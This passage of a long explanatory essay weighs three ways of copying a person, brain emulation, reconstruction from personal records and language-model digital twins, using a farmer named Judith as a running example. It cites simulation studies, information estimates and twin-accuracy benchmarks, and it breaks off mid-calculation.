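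Some properties of a brain follow from its wiring. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a model with the fly's real wiring and random values for everything else. The model correctly predicted whether cells respond to light or to dark, but it did badly at predicting which cells detect motion, and in which direction. It needed training on a visual task before it got motion detection right as well.

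In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) object that settings found through training may work only for the training task. They propose reading the settings from the tissue instead. New microscopy methods can show which proteins a synapse contains and how they are arranged, as well as where the synapse is. A machine-learning system would translate these images into the numbers a simulator needs and estimate the uncertainty of each.

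To train a system to infer how neurons and synapses behave from images of their molecules, experimenters would have to measure how those in a piece of tissue respond to controlled disturbances, then image the molecules in the same tissue. They would repeat this for hundreds of types of synapse and cell. The trained system could then work from images alone, which avoids the difficulty of recording in a living human brain. Datasets of this kind don't exist yet. Kording and colleagues suggest starting with the retina, where the input is light and the cell types are well known, and they accept that the programme fails if it can't succeed even there.

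Their proposal infers settings that stand for an "equivalence class", a group of microscopic arrangements with the same net effect, rather than trying to recover every true microscopic value. The test is whether those settings predict responses to disturbances that are new to the system. The two-synapse example shows why this is the right test. A static image also can't show which neuromodulators were active at a given moment, so the system would have to predict a range of responses for different states of the brain.

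### The detail depends on the task

Knowing in advance which details matter would save a great deal of work. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, looked for them in the wiring of a fruit fly larva. He simulated the 2,825 neurons at the core of its brain using a simple model with no adjustable neuron properties. He then made 1,000 scrambled versions in which every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections and its total outgoing strength, but the connections led to different neurons.

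The scrambled brains amplified activity about as strongly as the real one. On a measure of how much a signal can grow in a single step, the real wiring scored 1.325, the scrambled versions averaged 1.309, and a fully random network scored 2.079. But when only a few inputs were active, the real wiring kept activity within a fifth of the core, while the scrambled versions spread it over two-thirds. The exact wiring also gave the mushroom body, the insect's learning centre, an unusually large part in the network's main patterns of activity. These results come from a model, and Therianos makes no claim about activity in living larvae. Still, they suggest that averages may be enough to predict how excitable a brain is, but not which memories a smell will activate.

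*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this question by deleting neurons until a behaviour fails. The study began with an existing simulator of the fly's walking rhythm, which has 4,604 neurons. The simulator's creators had already found that 148 of them could produce the rhythm: one neuron that carries the command to walk, 144 motor neurons, and three neurons in between. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this small circuit on 32 new random draws of the simulator's parameters. It passed all 32, and its rhythm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.017 on average, though it fell by 0.332 in the worst draw.

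Removing any one or two of the three middle neurons destroyed the rhythm in every run, so every subset of 146 or 147 neurons that the researchers tested failed. They tested only deletions from this circuit, not all possible sets of that size. Replacing one of the three with its mirror-image partner from the other side of the body also failed. Adding 73 random neurons made almost no difference. Adding a particular fourth neuron helped, cutting the worst loss from 0.332 to 0.004, though the circuit can produce walking without it.

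The researchers then changed the task. One search looked for a circuit that kept the average rhythm strong, and the other for a circuit that kept enough separate motor neurons oscillating. The searches ended with 155 and 149 neurons. Both had to keep the command neuron and the motor neurons. Between them they kept 11 other neurons, only three of which appeared in both solutions.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The second task is easier, since roughly one oscillating motor neuron is enough to pass it. The 155-neuron circuit also can't be the smallest solution, because the original 148-neuron circuit passes the same rhythm test. Two of the original circuit's three middle neurons appear in the solution to the second task, so the two circuits match more closely than the headline comparison suggests. Mahdavi and colleagues say the experiment shows that the task makes a difference, but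 not that the difference is large. All their results concern simulators rather than animals.

They also tried a cruder model of a male fly's whole nervous system, with 176,422 neurons. Deleting 62,844 carefully chosen neurons lowered a similar score by less than 0.01, while deleting the same number at random lowered it by 0.727 on average. So a task may leave a large part of a network unused, but someone making a copy without knowing the task can't tell which part. Judith's brother knows what he wants to ask the copy tomorrow, but if he keeps it as a delegate for years, he will ask it things that nobody thought of when the laboratory decided what to leave out.

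### One extra pulse

Suppose the laboratory gets every setting right. The copy will still not do exactly what Judith does, because its starting state will differ slightly from hers. In a chaotic system a small difference grows roughly as

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ e^(*λt*)

where *d*₀ is the difference at the start, *t* is time and *λ* is the rate of growth. The formula applies only while the difference is small. Solving it for the time at which the difference reaches some tolerable limit *D* gives *t* = (1/*λ*) ln(*D*/*d*₀). Because of the logarithm, better scanning buys very little. If differences double every tenth of a second, a scan that is a thousand times more precise keeps the copy in step with Judith for one second longer.

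Nobody has measured *λ* for a whole human brain, but experiments on rodents suggest that small disturbances spread. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from the part of the cortex that processes whisker touch in living rats, and found that one extra pulse in one neuron produces about 28 extra pulses among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, there would be 784 at the next step and almost 22,000 at the one after. Inhibition must limit this growth, or a stray pulse would set off a seizure. London and colleagues calculated that the amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 mV independently of any stimulus. For comparison, a neuron in the fly model fires when its voltage rises 7 mV above rest.

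*Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* describes a similar, more recent finding in awake mice. When researchers used light to make a single neuron fire, activity quickly rose across a wide area around it. One neuron can even affect what an animal does. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* cites an experiment in which rodents could detect a rapid train of pulses triggered in one cell.

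London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably carries most of its information in firing rates, because the timing of single pulses is so unreliable. A rate is an average, so this conclusion favours scale separation. But it can't be true everywhere. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the pulses came within windows of a few milliseconds after a touch, and the number of pulses per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible. (A neuron that fires on three touches in ten must have a variance of at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while purely random firing at that rate would give 0.3.) A copy that averaged firing over a tenth of a second would lose this timing.

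### Matching a range of behaviour

A copy can therefore match, at most, the range of things Judith might do and how likely each of them is. It can't follow the exact course she takes. Suppose that, if time were rerun from the moment the offer reaches her, Judith would refuse it in 80% of the reruns, accept in 15% and ask for more time in 5%. A copy with the same three probabilities would be perfect by this standard, but it would give the same answer as Judith only about two times in three (0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665).

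One way to measure an imperfect copy's error is to find the outcome, or group of outcomes, whose probability differs most between the copy and her. If the copy refuses 75% of the time, accepts 15% and asks for more time 10%, the largest gap is 5 percentage points.

Nobody can calculate that gap for the real Judith, because her brother can restart the copy a hundred times from the same state but can put the offer to her only once. If he asks again, she will remember the first time. Across many questions, he could check that when the copy gives an answer in 80% of its runs, Judith gives the same answer about 80% of the time. But a model based only on how people in general answer might also pass that check.

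A person's decision can be predictable even when the pulses of individual neurons are not. If Judith promised her father that she would never sell, she may refuse in virtually every rerun, whatever individual neurons do. Small disturbances matter most when she is close to undecided. People's inconsistent answers to surveys show that they are close to undecided on some questions, but not that stray pulses cause the inconsistency.

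### Aaronson's argument from physics

All this assumes that the copy can at least get the probabilities right. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explores a way in which even that might be impossible. His argument has four premises:

1. Some microscopic facts about a brain are unknown quantum states, which nobody can copy.
2. The brain's dynamics can amplify these facts until they change what a person does.
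3. No level of description cleanly separates the facts that matter to a person's choices from this microscopic detail.
4. For some of the microscopic facts, there are no correct probabilities that a modeller could use in their place.

The first premise rests on the *no-cloning theorem*. A quantum system can be in a *superposition*, or combination, of two states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. Suppose a machine copies each state perfectly, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so if the machine receives |0⟩ + |1⟩, it must produce |0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩ (leaving out a constant factor). Two copies of the input would be (|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩), which also contains |0⟩|1⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩. So no machine can copy every state. Measuring the state first doesn't help, because measurement generally disturbs it.

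For the second premise, Aaronson points to the *ion channels* in a neuron's membrane, tiny pores whose opening and closing helps determine whether the neuron fires. The third premise is that scale separation does not hold. If it does, a copier can ignore the quantum states, just as a computer engineer ignores individual electrons.

The fourth premise is the most unusual. Aaronson needs what economists call *Knightian uncertainty*, where nobody can justify any particular probabilities. Ordinary quantum randomness would not be enough, because physicists can state its probabilities exactly, and a copy could then use a random-number generator to match the range of Judith's behaviour. He suggests that Knightian uncertainty might come from quantum states left over from the beginning of the universe, which reach the brain before anyone has had a chance to measure them. If so, nobody could know whether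 a copy had even the right odds. Aaronson presents this as a possibility worth investigating and doesn't claim that brains work this way.

Critics of quantum theories of the mind often cite a calculation in the physicist Max Tegmark's *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). *Decoherence* is the process by which contact with the surroundings destroys the observable effects of a superposition. Tegmark estimated that it takes between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in the brain, while the activity involved in thought takes a thousandth to a tenth of a second. He concluded that the brain is not a quantum computer. He was arguing against an earlier theory by Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, which requires superpositions to last.

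Aaronson's argument doesn't require quantum superpositions to last. A quantum event could open or close an ion channel, and the effect would still spread even if the superposition disappeared at once. But decoherence does limit the argument's first premise. It explains why the strength of a synapse behaves like an ordinary physical quantity, which the no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent anyone from copying. The theorem rules out copying only the remaining microscopic details.

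Physiology can help determine how much that remainder matters. *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* describes a detailed model of one neuron from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. In the model, random ion-channel activity shifted the timing of the neuron's pulses by only 0.02 to 0.15 milliseconds on average, while the random release of chemicals at synapses shifted it by 1 to 7 milliseconds. These results don't refute the second premise, because if differences double every tenth of a second, an effect a hundred times smaller takes only two-thirds of a second longer to reach the same size.

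The fourth premise has much less support. In the model, all sources of noise have ordinary probabilities, and nobody has shown that neurons contain a kind of noise that can't be described this way. Without that premise, Aaronson's argument rules out only a copy that reproduces Judith's future exactly, which chaos had already made impractical. A copy could still match the probabilities of the different things she might do.

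## Reconstructing a mind from the records a person leaves

Suppose the laboratory never scanned Judith, but her brother still has forty years of her letters, her survey answers, the farm accounts and a few hours of family video. To rebuild a mind from these, somebody would collect the records, search for a mind that would have produced them if it had lived her life, and run that mind on a computer. Her brother could then ask it about the lower field. Collecting the records takes patience, and running the mind raises the same problems as running a scanned brain, but the search is specific to this proposal.

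### From records to a running model

Chalmers imagines a superintelligent AI reconstructing a person from records such as brain scans, genetic material, recordings, writings and other people's memories. With extensive video and detailed brain images, he thinks, the AI might in principle build something close to a *functional isomorph*, a system whose parts play the same causal roles as the parts of the original brain. That would be an emulation made without slicing up the brain. He leaves open whether a reconstructed Einstein would be Einstein himself, as if waking from a long coma, or only a copy.

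A much simpler form of reconstruction already exists. In *Sideloading*, Turchin (2024) gives a language model a book-length description of a living person, who then corrects the model until its answers sound right. The term "sideloading" comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a man who expects to die models his own personality so that the model can help his son.

Turchin made a model of himself. He ranked facts by how well they predict his behaviour, with his age, nationality and mother tongue near the top and the name of his literature teacher near the bottom. The most predictive facts go into the prompt, where the model can use all of them for every answer. Other memories, including fifteen years of diaries, go into a separate file that the model can search, and a third file holds chat logs as examples of his style. He adds facts when the model gets one wrong, and rules or examples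 when the tone is off.

In summer 2024, Turchin estimated that the model got 70% of facts right and 20% of what he calls the "vibe", and that it produced almost no brilliant insights. In one test, he had it write an interesting tweet. The results were mostly banal and got no response when posted. The 70% is probably too high, because he was grading a model of himself on the kind of question he had expected and prepared for. He thinks the files hold about a tenth of the memories he could write down if he had time. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, but even a better model has no access to what is missing from the files.

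Sideloading needs a living subject to mark the answers, which memorial chatbots lack because they imitate people who have died. The app Replika originally centred on a chatbot of Roman Mazurenko, who died in 2015, but according to Turchin it later switched to AI girlfriends and disconnected the Mazurenko chatbot.

*Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes a more elaborate attempt, from early 2026, to simulate a Russian scientist and transhumanist who died suddenly in 2022. The project built its model from about 4,000 pages of private messages, scientific papers and his mother's recollections, but Kiriluk had never kept a diary. His closest friend found that the model conveyed his style, slang and interests very accurately. Other people reacted badly, mostly because of their religion or their views on consciousness. The model forgets things, keeps returning to his unfinished doctorate,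 and has to be corrected by hand every day.

Some of what makes this model lifelike doesn't come from the records. Its messages include complaints about itching legs and jumps in blood sugar, which fit what its makers knew of Kiriluk's health. But a program picks these complaints at random, and after one about blood sugar, the subject can't come up again for 25 messages. The makers added that rule because early versions repeated themselves, not because Kiriluk complained at that rate. Friends can recognise his slang, but they can't check what he would have said about something he never discussed.

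### Many minds behind the same letters

The main objection to reconstruction is that records *underdetermine* the mind behind them. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person's records are outputs, things she said, wrote or did on particular occasions.
2. Many different minds would have produced the same outputs on those occasions.
3. Some of those minds would disagree about cases that the records don't cover.
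4. So the records alone don't settle what the person would say about those cases.

Suppose Judith once told a cousin in a letter that she would never sell the lower field. She might have written this because she promised her father to keep it, or because she thought nobody would ever offer enough. Her letters could be identical for forty years under either reason, as long as no serious offer came. But if a neighbour offered twice the market price, she would refuse if she had made the promise and accept if she had only doubted that anyone would offer enough.

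The second premise is hard to deny. Even the lobster's stomach rhythm, which is far simpler than a letter, can come from any of more than 450,000 model circuits. The third premise is easier to attack, because it may be false for a particular question. If Judith had already turned down eleven offers for the field, some of them very high, almost any mind that fitted her records would turn down the twelfth. The objection therefore has to be made question by question, and it is weakest where the new case closely resembles old ones. Choosing the simplest mind that fits her records would produce a single answer, but that answer could be wrong, because her reasons may not have been simple.

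### Counting the bits

One way to judge how far records narrow the search is to measure them in *bits*. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer on a five-point scale carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, so 500 of them carry at most

500 × log₂ 5 ≈ 1,160 bits.

The real figure is lower, because people's answers are partly predictable. If half of respondents choose one option and 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% choose the other four, an answer carries about 1.9 bits, and the total falls to about 960 bits. The total falls further if some answers help predict others.

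Letters hold much more information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that English has about 5 characters per word and carries only about 1 bit per character, because a reader can often guess the next letter. If Judith wrote 500 words a week for forty years, her letters would total about a million words, or 5 million bits. In an extreme case, Robert Shields, a minister and teacher in Washington state, left a diary of about 37.5 million words, or about 190 million bits.

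In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated how much information people hold in long-term memory, using a method that Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took tests sensitive enough to pick up even vague memories. Often a second group took the test without having seen or heard the material, which showed how much people could guess. Landauer divided the amount retained by the time spent memorising and got about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime that comes to somewhat more than a billion bits, though the estimate could be out by a factor of ten.

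The brain could physically store far more. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) repeats an upper bound on its storage capacity, based on 100 trillion synapses and about 5 bits to specify the strength of each.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| 500 answers on a five-point scale | at most 1,160 |
| Judith's letters, a million words | about 5 million |
| Shields's diary, 37.5 million words | about 190 million |
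| What a person remembers, by Landauer's estimate | about 1 billion |
| A century of behaviour at 10 bits a second, without sleep | about 32 billion |
| Strengths of 100 trillion synapses | about 500 trillion |

The fifth row uses Zheng and Meister's estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, whether someone is typing, playing Tetris or memorising a pack of cards. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. If the estimate is roughly right for deliberate behaviour, even a perfect record of everything Judith ever chose to do would contain less than a ten-thousandth of the information in the last row.

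Survey answers contain about 1,160 bits of information, roughly a millionth of the billion bits that Landauer estimates a person remembers, and analysis can't supply the missing independent bits. If a reconstruction based on a survey gets the rest of Judith right, that information must have come from something other than her answers.

The table's figures don't show how much of a person's mind each record captures. Shields's diary comes to about a fifth of Landauer's figure, but it certainly doesn't contain a fifth of his mind. Washington State Magazine's *The Constant Diarist* (2025) describes what he logged, often in five-minute steps: meals, prices, the weather, how many people came to church. He never reread it. The journalist Marc Fisher noticed that the diary contained no explanation or defence of anything Shields did, and somebody trying to predict his judgement in a new case would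 need his reasons most.

Landauer's figure isn't the size of a mind either. He called a follow-up paper *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*, and Merkle points out that he didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle. A copy also doesn't need every bit in the last row, since many different synaptic settings can produce the same behaviour. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) notes that capacity is hard to define and published estimates vary enormously. It also lists other places where the brain might store information, including RNA and the branches of individual neurons.

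It takes only 33 bits to single out one person among 8 billion, so Judith's survey answers could easily be unique to her. That alone wouldn't make them a guide to what she thinks about the field, since her fingerprint is also unique and reveals nothing about her opinions.

### Starting from what people share

The strongest reply to the underdetermination argument is that nobody has to search through all possible minds. Chalmers says that because human systems are built under known constraints, even limited records might allow a good deal of reverse engineering. Judith has the same brain regions and basic emotions as other people, and much the same knowledge of English and of sheep, so the records only need to supply what is specific to her.

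*Cellular computation and cognition* roughly estimates the saving. If any of the cortex's 10 billion neurons could connect to any other, a full wiring diagram would take 10²⁰ bits. But evolution has fixed much of the layout. If each neuron could only make or break connections with ten others, 10¹¹ bits would be enough. That is a billion times fewer, but still 20,000 times more than Judith's letters contain.

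Bayes' rule shows how shared structure and personal records combine. For any candidate mind *m* and a set of records *R*,

*P*(*m* | *R*) ∝ *P*(*R* | *m*) × *P*(*m*)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability of such a mind before anyone looks at the records. The term before it is the probability that such a mind would have produced those records. Suppose that among farmers who might have written Judith's letter to her cousin, one in five is keeping a promise and four in five are waiting for a better price. If both kinds are equally likely to write it, the odds of a promise stay at 1 to 4. Her brother then finds another letter, in which she says that their father would turn in his grave if strangers ploughed that field. If someone keeping a promise is twelve times as likely to write this as someone waiting for a better price, the odds become 12 to 4, and the probability of a promise rises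 from 20% to 75%. One sentence can change the probability this much because the prior had already reduced the possibilities to two.

By the same rule, the method fails when two minds are equally likely to have produced all the records, because only the prior can then favor one over the other. The reconstruction gives a typical farmer's answer in Judith's prose style, and a reader could easily mistake that answer for hers.

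A model's prior assumptions can also outweigh evidence in the records. Turchin's model portrayed him as more aggressive and vulgar than he is and invented vulgar episodes in his past, errors he could correct because he was there to read the answers. He suspects that the language model's stereotypes about his age and nationality outweighed what he had written about himself.

### What Judith never wrote down

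How far a good prior can fill the gaps depends on what is missing. Take the code to Judith's safe. It has four digits, so it amounts to only 13 bits, a tiny fraction of what her letters contain. But if she picked it at random and never wrote it down, her letters are equally compatible with all 10,000 codes, and no superintelligence can do better than guess. (Turchin includes passwords and similar secrets in his tests for this kind of model.)

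Unlike a safe code, most private memories affect what people do. A bereavement that Judith never mentions might show in the months when she stopped writing, or in the subjects she avoided afterwards, and a good enough reader might work out what had happened. Her father's refusal of an earlier offer for the field would be harder to infer. She may remember it vividly, but it might have changed nothing she did until somebody made another offer.

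Views Judith never voiced are easier to recover than the code, because opinions tend to be correlated. Suppose she thinks her brother is hopeless with money. Her remarks about debt or other people's spending may hint at it, but her silence on the subject reveals much less. If the prior probability that she holds this view is 30%, and someone who held it would have a 95% chance of never putting it in a letter, then forty years of silence lower the probability only to 29%. A model that inferred from her silence that she had no complaint would be badly overconfident.

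What Judith wrote also depended on who would read it. She may be cheerful in letters to her mother and cautious in letters to the bank. Turchin warns that what people publish often reflects only a public persona, and that many important events happen in private or entirely in the mind. Even diaries can have an audience. Shields gave his to a university on condition that it stay closed until he and his wife had died, which removed one reason for holding back, but he also hoped that historians and psychologists would find it useful.

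Whether a letter's audience is a source of error depends on what someone wants to learn from it. Judith's letters to her brother, tact included, are the best evidence of what she would say to him, but he has to correct for the tact if he wants to know what she privately thinks. Letters to several people about the same event would help, because they show how she adjusts her story to the reader. If she is alive and can be reached, asking her would be better still.

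### The preserved brain

The first premise of the underdetermination argument doesn't apply when the record is a preserved brain, because Judith's brain is the organ that produced her mind's outputs, rather than one of those outputs. If her memory of the safe code survives anywhere after her death, it is in her brain.

The survey described below asked about *aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation*, in which technicians fix the brain with chemicals and then store it at a very low temperature. The method preserves the wiring, and scientists expect it to keep proteins and other large molecules in place. But it stops all activity and lets the brain's electrical and chemical gradients fade, so memories can survive only if the brain stores them in its structure. One reason to think it does is that patients keep their long-term memories after operations in which surgeons cool them and halt their circulation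 until the brain's electrical activity stops.

For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had presented work at a conference on computational neuroscience. The median respondent gave a 41% probability that a brain preserved in this way would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median probability that somebody could in theory use such a brain to make an emulation with the original's long-term memory behaviour was 40%.

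For that second question, respondents were to imagine that the emulator had a detailed map of one animal's preserved brain, but recordings of living activity only from other members of its species. Structure shared across the species had to fill the gap, which bears directly on the argument about priors. When recordings from the same individual were also available, the median rose to 62%. So these neuroscientists thought that even a complete map could leave out something personal that recordings would capture.

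Answers to the question about decoding memories clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents held a view close to the median of 41%. The medians for decoding some memories and for a full emulation are almost equal, which is odd because an emulation would need far more information. Perhaps many respondents answered both questions by judging whether memory is structural at all. Only 12% of the invited memory researchers and 7% of the conference group responded, and those who did may not be typical.

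A majority, 70.5%, agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths. Cook doubts this. He points out that most of the tiny spines that mark synapses in the mouse or human hippocampus last far less than a lifetime, and that fruit fly larvae trained to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. He speculates that neurons store memories in the nucleus, in patterns of gene activity. If he is right, a wiring map could miss Judith's memories even if the preserved tissue still contained traces of them.

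The respondents expected a human emulation later than the forecasters who predict one from the mid-2040s. The respondents' median dates were 2045 for a roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Part of the difference may come from the survey's definition, which required an emulation to behave indistinguishably from the original. A few seconds of simulated activity would not meet that standard.

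All the survey's probabilities also assume perfect preservation. Kiriluk's brain is in storage at the Russian cryonics company KrioRus, but he died without warning, and brain tissue begins to deteriorate once blood stops flowing. Turchin suggests using a sideload to check the recovered memories if anyone ever tries to restore such a brain. Judith's letters could be used to check an emulation of her in the same way. They could show that a copy was wrong if it remembered the wrong father or had never heard of the lower field, though they don't determine her whole mind.

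## Language models that answer as a particular person

Judith's third substitute, the language model with her survey answers, is the cheapest of the three. Researchers have tested similar models, called digital twins, on thousands of people. They usually hold back some of a person's answers, have the twin predict them, and compare its predictions with the real answers. The twins score impressively on some measures and poorly on others.

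### From interview to answer

Most digital twins are ordinary language models with a very long prompt. Their builders collect data about somebody, write it up as a persona, and send the persona to the model with a new question and the permitted answers, from which the model picks one. The model itself doesn't change, so Judith's twin and her brother's would be the same program with different prompts.

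Park and colleagues used an AI interviewer to talk to each of their 1,052 participants for about two hours. It followed a fixed script and added follow-up questions. The interviews averaged 6,491 words. In the latest version of the study, from November 2026, each prompt contains a participant's interview, survey answers or both, along with up to four questions from the General Social Survey. The model Claude Opus 5.5 then answers as that participant.

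A twin could score well by finding the answers in its own prompt. To prevent this, the researchers removed the target questions from the survey data. They also screened all 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions and dropped 27 survey questions that were too close to something in the interview. Even so, the interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten or so. For example, the model can infer that a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the other half, the model had little information beyond its general picture of what such a person would say.

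Much of the other research uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, mental abilities and economic preferences. They also took part in classic experiments and answered some questions twice. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the original digital twins built from the dataset predicted held-back answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of the accuracy people achieve when they answer the same questions again. The twins reproduced about half of the experimental effects.

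### What 86% means

The field's best-known figure comes from the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study, in which twins built from interviews agreed with people's answers 85% as often as people agreed with their own answers when retested. A revision from earlier in 2026, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave separate figures for each kind of data, and the latest version gives the raw rates of agreement. The table's third column shows the raw rates divided by people's test–retest consistency of 79.5%.

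| Basis of the prediction | Earlier 2026 revision, relative to test–retest | Latest version, relative to test–retest | Latest version, answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | – | 75% | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 74% | 76% | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 82% | 87% | 69.3% |
| Twin with interview | 83% | 87% | 69.4% |
| Twin with both | 86% | 92% | 72.8% |
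| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 100% | 100% | 79.5% |

The first row uses no information about any individual, yet it reaches 75% of people's own consistency. Twins that received only demographic facts, such as age, race and political party, did barely better. The useful part of the scale is therefore from about 75% to 100%. Personal data produced a substantial gain, as the twins with both kinds of data covered about two-thirds of that range, (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67.

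When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview, agreement fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Agreement was 68.7% when they replaced the transcript with bullet points that kept the facts but not the person's way of speaking.

Personal data also improved predictions of personality. The correlation between predicted and actual trait scores rose from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.95 when people retook the test themselves. Personal data didn't help in the five money games. With choices rescaled from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for the twins with the most data, 0.28 for the sample average, and 0.21 for people's own earlier choices. Twins with interviews and surveys were slightly worse than demographic twins at ranking people by how generous they would be. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal what people say they value,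 but not how they act when money is at stake. If so, an interview in which Judith calls the lower field priceless may be a poor guide to what she would do if offered money for it.

Three of the study's authors co-founded Simile, a company that sells such simulations, and a fourth holds shares in it. The data collection and first analyses predate the company.

### Nineteen studies with new questions

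A language model's training data may include a great deal about a survey as old as the General Social Survey, so Peng, Gui and colleagues tested twins on mostly new material in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in Science Advances in 2026). They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or to let an algorithm screen job applicants. Each participant's twin, GPT-4.1 prompted with the person's full record, answered the same questions.

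Their accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (length of the scale)

If Judith answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or about 83%. The twins averaged 74.8%. Random answers would have scored 62.9%. The same model scored 73.4% with no information about anyone and 74.6% with 14 demographic facts. So several hundred answers per person raised the score by 1.4 percentage points over no information and by 0.2 points over demographics, and the 0.2-point difference could easily be chance.

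Peng and colleagues also measured, for each outcome, whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The correlation averaged 0.197, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Personal data made a clearer difference on this measure, since the average was 0.145 with demographics alone and 0.080 with a blank persona. The 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study had reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person. With that method, a twin's score rises when it correctly predicts preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as liking holidays more than dental surgery.

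The paper describes five distortions, the first of which is *insufficient individuation*. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers were on average 0.252 away from its own person's, but only 0.175 away from those of the model with a blank persona. The second distortion is *stereotyping*. A twin's answers were closer still, at 0.132, to those of a twin given only demographics. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people* explains stereotyping as answering like an average woman rather than one particular woman.

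*Representation bias* means that the twins were more accurate for some groups, particularly people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics. *Ideological biases* are consistent leans in the twins' opinions. Compared with the answers of the people they represented, the twins' answers described others as fairer and more trustworthy, and expressed less objection to targeted advertising and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm.

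The last distortion is *hyper-rationality*. The twins had near-perfect knowledge where people made mistakes, and they lacked some well-known irrational habits. One is the default effect, people's tendency to stick with an option already selected for them. The twins didn't show it in a newly designed experiment but showed it strongly in a famous one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the famous one.

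Park and colleagues looked for the same distortions in their own twins and found most of them greatly reduced. Demographic twins matched a generic simulation's answers 75% of the time and the actual person's 61% of the time. Twins built with interviews and surveys matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. They also resembled the person slightly more than they resembled the demographic stereotype, and had almost no partisan lean. But they were just as hyper-rational as before. The two studies used different models, personal data and questions, so we can't tell which change caused the improvement.

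### Six farmers and their twins

The same set of answers can easily produce both a score of 85% and a correlation of 0.2. Suppose six farmers rate, from 0 to 10, how much they care that farmland stays in the family.

| Farmer | Own answer | Twin's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Carol | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Dev | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Ella | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Judith | 10 | 7 | 3 |

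The errors add up to 9, so the average error is 1.5 points on a ten-point scale and the accuracy is 85%. The correlation between the two columns of answers is only 0.22. The accuracy is high mostly because farmers tend to answer around 7. A program that answered 7 for everybody would make errors of 4, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 3, which also add up to 9, so it would score 85% as well.

The twins are least accurate for Ann and Judith, whose views are unusual, and give the same answer for both. A buyer could not use the twins to decide which of the two women to approach.

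The correlation can also improve while accuracy barely changes. On Peng and colleagues' question about feeling a lack of control, using the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but raised accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%. Twins like these can rank people in roughly the right order but place them at the wrong points on the scale.

### What is left after the average

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out how much of a twin's success depends on the individual. They divided each answer into the *item mean*, which is the average answer to the question, and the person's *deviation* from that average. The deviation consists of *stable signal*, which would remain if she answered again, and *noise*, which changes from one occasion to the next.

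The stable signal has two parts. The first is the *person signal*, a person's general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. The second is the *person-by-item signal*, the stable part of a person's answer that neither the item mean nor this general tendency explains.

The six farmers' item mean is 6.8, so Judith's answer of 10 is a deviation of 3.2. Suppose that her answers would average 9.3 if someone could ask her again and again without her remembering. The other 0.7 is noise. If she also tends to answer half a point higher than other people whatever the question, the answer breaks down as

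10 = 6.8 (item mean) + 0.5 (person signal) + 2.0 (person-by-item signal) + 0.7 (noise)

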